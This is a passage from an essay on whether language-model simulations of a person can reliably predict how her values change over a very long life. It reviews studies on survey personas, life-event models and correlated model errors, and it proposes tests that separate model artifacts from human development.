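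*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on data from LISS, a Dutch survey panel. The models received information about 500 people, including answers from before 2023, and predicted answers the same people gave later. The main questions covered subjects such as health, work, religion, politics and personality. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of the answers. The best model matched 52% when given background facts such as age and income, and 54% when also given earlier answers.

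Years of earlier answers therefore added only about two percentage points to the result from background facts. The personas reproduced the overall distribution of answers better, especially on family, politics, values and religion. They did worst on people with unusual combinations of answers, which is a poor sign for the researcher, whose equal regard for strangers and friends may well be unusual. The test also provides little evidence about change, because a model can predict an answer correctly when the person has given the same one for 20 years.

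In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) directly tested predictions of how people change. They surveyed 1,034 American adults three times between September and November 2026, after their language model's training data ended. Their system used only each person's first answers and the public news since then to predict how that person's confidence in the economy would change over eight weeks.

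It predicted changes between groups much better than changes in individuals. The eight weeks included the midterm elections and a fall in share prices. The gaps between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or people with and without shares, changed much as predicted, with a correlation of 0.93, or 0.77 without the comparisons between parties. For individuals, the correlation was only 0.089 after allowing for where each person had started. That was better than 999 of 1,000 sets of shuffled predictions, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how people changed.

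Individual changes of this kind may be hard to predict. A statistical model trained on the actual outcomes, with additional information about people's psychology and finances, reached only 0.168. Confidence in the economy also changes much more readily than moral values do. But a run of the researcher is a forecast about one woman, so success at predicting groups would be weak evidence that the run was right about her.

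Larger models may not simulate change over time more realistically. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, had 34 models rate the engagement, creativity and trust of 300 simulated employees over six workdays. On average, the models got the direction of 84% of known relationships right, such as conscientious people being more engaged at work. They were much worse at reproducing how one person's different states rise and fall together from day to day. A model's size had little to do with how realistic this day-to-day variation was, and a mid-sized open model, Gemma 2 27B, came closest to the human amount.

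### Fifteen years and longer

*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period. It describes a system called LifeMem and uses data from 100 people who answered all 15 rounds of Understanding Society, a British household survey, between 2009 and 2024. LifeMem stores the life events each person reported and retrieves the five most relevant to each question. It also gives each person a small set of extra weights and updates them after every round, replaying a few older events so that new ones don't erase them. LifeMem therefore combines two of the ways an operator could help the researcher remember her life.

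One test compared how often people and their imitations moved from one answer to another between rounds, with 0 meaning a perfect match. With a small Llama model, LifeMem scored 0.33, while a fixed profile from the first round scored 0.39. With the fixed profile, the model gets the same information every year and runs without randomness, so it should always give the same answer to the same question. By this measure, LifeMem was only moderately better than a simulation in which nobody changes. The improvement was similar with a Qwen model, but with a Ministral model it was small enough to be due to chance.

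Supplying events from other people's lives gave worse results, so a person's own history did matter. Removing the extra weights also worsened the match with all three models, though again the difference with Ministral could have been chance. This somewhat supports the view that text alone isn't enough to imitate how people develop.

LifeMem received each person's real events up to the year in question, an advantage the simulated researcher wouldn't have. If an imitation wrongly predicted that someone would become withdrawn, the next round's record of a new job or marriage could correct it. In a run to age 300, the model would invent those events itself. The score is also a total for the whole group, so changing the answers of the right number of people, but the wrong people, wouldn't lower a model's score. Most of the questions were about things like housing, work, income and family.

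In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) removed the yearly corrections. They trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life events of about 52,000 people in a long-running German survey, then tested it on 13,000 others. Given a person's life up to some point, the model had to predict all the remaining recorded events, which covered 23 years on average. The types of event it predicted overlapped with the real ones by 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. When predicting only the next event, it got both the type and the person's age right 35% of the time, compared with 15% for the best alternative. In one example, a network trained on the survey alone kept repeating the same events.

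This is good evidence that a model can continue a life story coherently for decades. But a list of jobs, marriages and illnesses doesn't show what the person cared about. Liu and colleagues also say it is unclear how much some of the model's patterns, such as the gap between men's and women's incomes, come from the survey rather than from stereotypes learned earlier. And the model writes only one future for each person, with no reliable indication of how likely it is.

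The model also had thousands of examples of other people's lives through their fifties, sixties and seventies. A test more like a run to 300 would leave the oldest ages out of the training data and measure how well the model predicted them.

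## Tests to tell human change from model error

Leaving the oldest people out of the training data is one of seven tests an operator could apply to the simulated researcher. Each test repeats a run, or measures it again, with one thing changed. If her new view of promises depends on something that couldn't affect a real woman, such as the software that searches her diary, at least part of that view comes from model error. If the view depends on something that should matter, such as what she was like at 40, human development remains a possible explanation.

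| What the operator changes | What stays the same | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| How much simulated time passes | Amount of text, model, memory method | A proposal, with related controls in studies of coding sessions |
| The age stated in the prompt | The person's history | Experiments with single survey answers |
| The memory method | Person, model, outside events | An experiment covering 15 years of survey data |
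| The model or the random seed | Person, outside events, memory method | Experiments with 20-turn debates |
| The starting person | Model, outside events, memory method | Experiments with single life events and short surveys |
| The ages included in training | Type of model, questions | A proposal, though models with a cutoff by date exist |
| The way of measuring values | The run itself | Experiments with questionnaires, games and short scenarios |

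Two runs can differ by chance even when the operator changes nothing, so the original run needs repeating too. Suppose identical runs vary in how much weight the researcher, at age 300, gives a promise to a stranger, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 50 runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.06, which makes a true effect of 0.1 hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 450 runs of each kind.

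The amount of random variation also depends on how the operator builds the simulated person. The method in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cut the rate at which simulated people on the Qwen model switched sides on a repeated question to 7.4%, slightly below the human rate.

A comparison can also start later than age 40. The design in *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* copies each simulated person into different conditions and compares the copies' later lives. An operator could likewise copy the researcher at 120 and change the memory method for half of the copies. The copies would soon diverge by chance, so only averages over many of them would be informative.

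### Time, stated age and memory

The full run adds about 950 million words between the ages of 40 and 300. To find out whether that much text alone changes the researcher, the operator needs an equally long run in which much less time passes. The model could produce one by narrating her days in far more detail. James Joyce's *Ulysses* covers a single day in roughly 265,000 words. At that pace, 950 million words would cover slightly less than ten years, and she would be about 50 at the end.

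If she also stops caring about promises to strangers in this run, the change didn't require centuries of experience, and the likely cause is the amount of text or the way the system handles it. If she hardly changes, the change in the full run depends on simulated time passing. Stories about immortals could still explain that change, because a diary only begins to resemble them once its author has outlived everyone she knew.

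The extra text needs to have content. Ding and colleagues found that a chatbot's manner shifted about as much after text from an unrelated coding session as after the real session, but text without content had no such effect. Padding the diary with nonsense would therefore probably understate the effect of ordinary text. But if the padding is detailed narration, the model may mistake it for a novel.

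To test the effect of stated age, the operator gives the model the same diary excerpt several times, stating the writer's age as 40, 90 or 300. A real woman who learned that her birth certificate was wrong probably wouldn't change her opinion of promises. If the simulated woman's opinion changes with the stated age, the model is responding to the number. The excerpt should contain few clues to her age, so that it doesn't contradict the stated one.

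Li and colleagues ran a short version of this test in their loneliness study, using survey prompts that differed only in whether they stated an age group. Adding the age group didn't consistently make the average scores more accurate. An operator should also check the averages as well as the differences. DeepSeek's estimate of the loneliness gap between old and young people in France was off by only 0.06 points because it underestimated both groups' loneliness by about 0.7 points.

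The wording of the age label may also matter, so *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes seven alternative prompt formats when it compares how a stated age affects a model's ratings of pictures with how age affects human ratings. It also cautions against assuming that an age phrase supplies a biography, memories or life experience. A small effect of the label is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do with 260 years of diary entries.

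The memory test runs the simulated researcher through the same outside events with different memory methods, such as summaries, retrieval or nightly training. In the LifeMem study, Wang and colleagues gave the same models the histories of the same 100 people in several ways. With the Ministral model, the mismatch with real people's changes between survey rounds was 0.35 when the model could read each full history and 0.47 when it retrieved only a few events, where 0 is a perfect match. With the other two models, the results for these methods differed by 0.02 or less. How much the memory method matters evidently depends on the model.

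If memory methods meant to imitate the same kind of human memory lead the researcher to different views, they can't all be right. Remembering everything and gradually forgetting would make for different lives, and the real woman might respond differently to each. If every method leads to the same view, the change probably doesn't come from a quirk of one of them.

A lack of change needs the same scrutiny. Experiments with *Elder-Sim* (2026), a platform that simulates elderly people in care, suggest that designers can reduce personality drift by constraining the system's architecture. If an operator can reduce drift, a simulated researcher who keeps her values until age 300 is no better evidence about the real woman than one who loses them.

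### Different models and different people

Repeating a run with new random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance, but not whether it reflects human change, because a model may return to its own attractor every time, as in the debates that Ko and Geiping repeated. Repeating the run with a different model is more useful, especially when the results differ, because two models that give clearly different averages for the same woman in the same conditions can't both be accurate.

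Human development should also depend on the person. Suppose the operator simulates a judge, a nun and a card sharp alongside the researcher, with the same model, memory method and world. If all four started far apart but give promises to strangers a weight of about 0.2 by age 300, the model probably caused the convergence. But living conditions can also make real people more alike. For example, a card sharp might start keeping promises in a town where everyone remembers a broken one for centuries.

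If the four end up different, the operator still has to check that the differences belong to the right people. In their survey of confidence in the economy, Lin and colleagues checked this by swapping predictions among people who had started at about the same level. If a swapped prediction fits someone as well as her own, the model has learned nothing useful about how she changes in particular.

They also removed information about each simulated household's identity and circumstances. The error in the national index barely changed, from 3.84 to 3.85 points, but the correlation between simulated and real changes in the gaps between groups fell from 0.34 to 0.09. A simulation can therefore predict the average well while ignoring the differences between people. If the operator checked only that simulated 90-year-olds were right on average, the imitation of the researcher could pass even if it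 ignored what distinguishes the researcher from other people that age.

### Leaving out everyone over 60

An operator could train a model without data from anyone over 60, then have it predict how people change between 60 and 90. Removing the older survey respondents would be easy, but it would be hard to remove everything else in the training data about old age, including obituaries, grandmothers' letters and *King Lear*. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), prompting a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events, so the exclusion has to happen during training.

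Researchers have tested language models on events past the cutoff date of their training text. *Time Machine Experiments* describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a smaller model with a 1913 cutoff and tests such models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The models' measured surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs than for earlier ones, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat. A cutoff by age is harder to set, because most documents have a publication date but people of any age can write about being old.

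A cheaper version would leave older people out of the survey data but start from an ordinary language model. Its success might be partly hindsight, because the model would already have read about retirement and widowhood. A model that had read nothing about them would be a fairer test, but it would have much less text to learn from. If it failed, the operator couldn't be sure whether predicting old age is hard or the model was weak.

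Suppose the model does fairly well, and its predictions for people aged 90, which is 30 years past the cutoff, are off by 0.1 on the promise scale. Human records become scarce at around 100, so a run to 300 goes about 200 years past the well-documented ages. If the error grows in proportion to the distance, it will be about 0.67 at 300. If it grows with the square of the distance, it will be about 4.4, more than four times the weight the researcher started with.

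Moving the cutoff to 40, 50 or 70 would show how the error grows over a few decades, but not whether it keeps growing in the same way or whether a change begins only at 150. A model might also pass the test because it predicts the effects of illness well, which would be little help in imitating a healthy woman of 300.

### Answers and choices

The last of the seven tests changes how the operator measures the researcher's values, not the run itself. Besides asking her about promises, the operator could send her a letter from a stranger she had promised to advise, and see whether she answers it. The letter should go to a copy of her that the operator then discards, so that the test doesn't become part of her life.

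Better information about a person can improve a model's predictions of what she says without improving its predictions of what she does. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Given only basic facts such as age and sex, a model predicted 60.4% of their answers to a social survey. With the interviews and answers to other surveys, it predicted 72.8%, not far below the 79.5% of answers that people repeated when asked again two weeks later.

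The participants also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Here the extra information didn't help. The average error was 0.27 with basic facts and 0.29 with the interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. The games are more relevant than the survey to whether the researcher keeps her promises.

Such gaps might occur because human questionnaires don't describe language models well, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses traits on which the models differ. It compares the models' self-descriptions with 2,500 samples of their behaviour and finds that they match for only one trait, verbosity. According to the study, language models judging the behaviour may agree with the self-descriptions when human raters don't. The researcher's operator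 should count answered letters, or have people read them, before relying on a model's judgement.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar problem when a model plays a character. Personas did not reliably change how the models behaved, even though the models described their own traits coherently. If the researcher at 300 dismisses promises to strangers in a questionnaire but still answers every letter, the run has probably changed how the model makes her talk. If her answers and choices change together, that is better evidence that the simulated woman has changed, though the model could still be the cause.

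### A worked example

Suppose the operator has done each of three kinds of run many times and measured how far the weight of a promise to a stranger falls from its starting value of 1. These numbers are invented.

| Run | Simulated years added | Words added | Stated age | Fall in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 260 | 950 million | 300 | 0.8 |
| Little-time run | 10 | 950 million | 50 | 0.6 |
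| Stated-age run | almost none | almost none | 300 | 0.1 |

Subtracting 0.6 and 0.1 from 0.8 leaves 0.1, but the operator can't conclude that the remainder is human development. That would be correct only if the effects added together and everything left over were human, and the operator has no grounds for assuming either.

A fourth run would show why. It would have ten simulated years and 950 million words, like the little-time run, but the prompt would give her age as 300. The results in the table are all compatible with the first three runs.

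| Fall in the fourth run | Effect of adding the other 250 years |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | A further fall of 0.15 |
| 0.80 | No change |
| 0.90 | A recovery of 0.10 |

If the fall is 0.65, the effects of the text and the label overlap, perhaps because both make her sound weary and there is a limit to how weary she can sound. If it is 0.80, they reinforce each other, and the other 250 years make no difference. If it is 0.90, those years make her slightly more careful about promises, but the fall caused by the text and the label hides this change.

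Even the share of the fall due to the text can depend on whether the operator adds the text or the label first, and neither order is the correct one. In the middle case, adding the long text first produces a fall of 0.6. Adding the label first produces a fall of 0.1, and adding the text after it brings the total fall to 0.8, so the text then accounts for 0.7.

There is fairly strong reason not to treat the full run's fall of 0.8 as evidence about long life. The little-time run ends when the researcher is about 50, so its result can be compared with real people of that age. If the weight falls by an average of 0.05 among similar people in their forties, a model that produces a fall of 0.6 is off by about 0.55. The full run uses the same model, memory method and amount of text, so its fall could come from the same error. The effect of the label is less certain, because a result of 0.1 with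 a standard error of 0.06 could be chance.

None of the runs shows how much weight the real woman would give such a promise at 300. That weight might fall by 0.8 for her too, in which case the full run would be right for the wrong reason. For example, perhaps outliving everyone does make people careless about strangers, but the model's carelessness comes from Čapek's play.

Changing the living conditions might distinguish between these explanations. In a town where nobody ages, the real woman could have good reasons to keep her promises, but a character borrowed from the play would probably still be weary.

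A change that fails a test can still resemble what would happen to a person. The memory test would detect a view that depends on whether her memory system keeps the story of the bicycle pump, but the real woman might forget the story too.

### When several models agree

Models from five companies might all predict that the researcher will stop caring about promises to strangers. How much their agreement strengthens the prediction depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently. They may not, because all five were probably trained on many of the same stories about immortals.

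Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Using simple classifiers applied to models' activations, Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. Those correlations would raise the rate to 9.8% for two models from the same family and 8.2% for two from different families.

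In their data, choosing a model from a different family helped even less than this calculation suggests. The rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Using more models may not help much either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by 15 models. Answers from different models had errors with a correlation of 0.591. If r is that correlation, N answers are worth

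N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. Thirty answers are therefore worth about 1.65, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.7. The models may share errors because they learned from similar text, but the questions themselves, or mistakes in the answer key, could produce the same pattern.

The evidence conflicts on whether an operator should choose models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer agree more often when both are wrong, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. The first study also finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so using better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

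All of these measurements require known correct answers, and there are none for people aged 300. The operator can partly make up for this by giving each model two opposite claims separately, such as "at 300 she will care less about strangers than she did at 40" and "at 300 she will care at least as much". Exactly one must be true, so if two models each accept both, the operator knows they share an error without knowing which claim is true.

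In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. It can't detect an error when two models consistently give the same wrong answer.

### How far existing validation reaches

Researchers who simulate people often show that a model matches human data in one setting, then use it in another where they have no human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that a match in the first setting cannot rule out systematic bias in the second. The match carries over only if the test questions resemble the training data no more than the new questions do, and if the model's errors don't distort the quantity the researchers want to estimate. The second condition is much harder to establish.

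For a run to 300, that quantity is change with age. Suppose a model overestimates the weight of a promise to a stranger by 0.1 at age 30 and underestimates it by 0.1 at 90, with the error changing steadily in between. Its average error over these ages is zero, so a reviewer might call it well calibrated. If the error kept changing at the same rate, it would reach −0.8 at 300, as large as the whole fall in the worked example.

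Tests of change should also include events after which people don't change, because a model that shows everybody changing will often be right about the people who do. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison of language models with 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant among people.

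Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses a smaller sample of real people to correct a large simulated one. If simulated 90-year-olds score 60 on average, and the model's predictions for the real 90-year-olds in the sample are 5 points too high on average, the corrected average is 55. The method can give unbiased results when its assumptions hold, but it can't correct simulated 300-year-olds because there are no real people of that age to sample.

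Tests of individual imitations have a similar limit. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls an earlier result from Park's interviews the strongest evidence that a model can match a particular person, but notes that the result covers questionnaires and tasks and doesn't follow people over time. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) adds that an imitation can pass at one level and fail at another. It might rank one person's traits in the right order but be wrong about how she differs from other people.

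If the researcher passed all seven tests, the operator could rule out several known artifacts as large causes of the change. The researcher could still be wrong because of an error common to every version of the run. For example, the same program might write all her colleagues and make them slightly more forgiving of broken promises than people are.

### Asking the real researcher

The early part of a run can be compared with the real researcher, who is still alive and is a better reference than any survey. Before the researcher turns 41, the operator could seal the model's predictions of how she will judge a set of promises at 41, 45 and 50, then compare them with her answers at those ages. She shouldn't see the predictions before answering, since reading that she will become careless might influence her. Asking her the same questions two weeks apart would show how much of any mismatch is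 ordinary inconsistency.

The imitated woman's real life will soon differ from the simulated one. For a fair comparison, the operator could tell a separate copy of the imitation about the events in her life as they happen, withhold her opinions, and see whether the copy changes as she does. Like the LifeMem study, this wouldn't test whether the model can invent a realistic life for her.

The survey by Lin and colleagues is a short version of sealed prediction, and it shows why testing over a few quiet months wouldn't be enough. Four weeks after the first round, 68% to 85% of people gave exactly the same answer to a given question, so a model could be right most of the time by predicting no change. Over those calm weeks, the simulation's predictions barely correlated with how individuals changed (0.005). The correlation rose to 0.059 over the next four weeks, which were more eventful.

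Comparing the imitation with the real person over several years, including some upheavals, would be far more informative. Even ten years would cover only about 4% of a 260-year run. But if the imitation was already wrong about her at 45, the operator would have good reason to stop.

### Looking inside the model

An operator with access to a model's activations could check whether it is still portraying the same researcher. Lu and colleagues had three chatbots play a range of characters, and the main difference between the characters was almost the same in all three models. The operator could record the model's average activations as it plays the researcher at 40, a weary immortal from fiction and the standard assistant, then track which of the three the simulated researcher most resembles as she ages.

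A steady movement towards the fictional immortal would strongly suggest that the model had changed characters, but it wouldn't prove it, because a real woman of 300 might have something in common with Elina Makropulos. The measurement is also far from complete, since the main differences between characters explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Ding and colleagues pushed a model along one such direction but did not reproduce the drift they had seen in its behaviour.

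*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a newer method, which trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the descriptions mentioned vampires or science fiction while the model was writing the researcher's diary, the operator would know to check whether fiction was shaping the entries. Nobody has yet applied the method to a simulated life of this kind.

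Models can still share mistakes when their activations are read instead of their written answers. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, classifiers that read activations made fewer errors than the models' written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated between models (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the written answers).

### Comparing the imitation with an emulation

If someone could build an accurate emulation of the researcher's brain, the operator could start the emulation and the imitation at age 40 in the same conditions and run each many times. The difference between their average values at age 300 would be a direct estimate of the model error, while the other tests give only indirect evidence of it. The operator should also compare the spread of outcomes.

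A few emulated lives could also provide the missing sample for statistical calibration. The operator could measure the imitation's average error against 20 emulations, then use it to correct the average from thousands of imitations, which take less computation to run. The correction would apply only to this woman in these conditions. The emulated women might reasonably object to being made to live for 260 years for this purpose.

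The emulation would also need validation, first against the living researcher and then against older people. A small error in how it simulated memory formation could build up over centuries, as an imitator's errors can. But its errors would come mainly from the scan and the model of the brain, while an imitator's come from text about people. If the two agreed about her at 300, that would therefore be better evidence than agreement between two language models trained on the same books.
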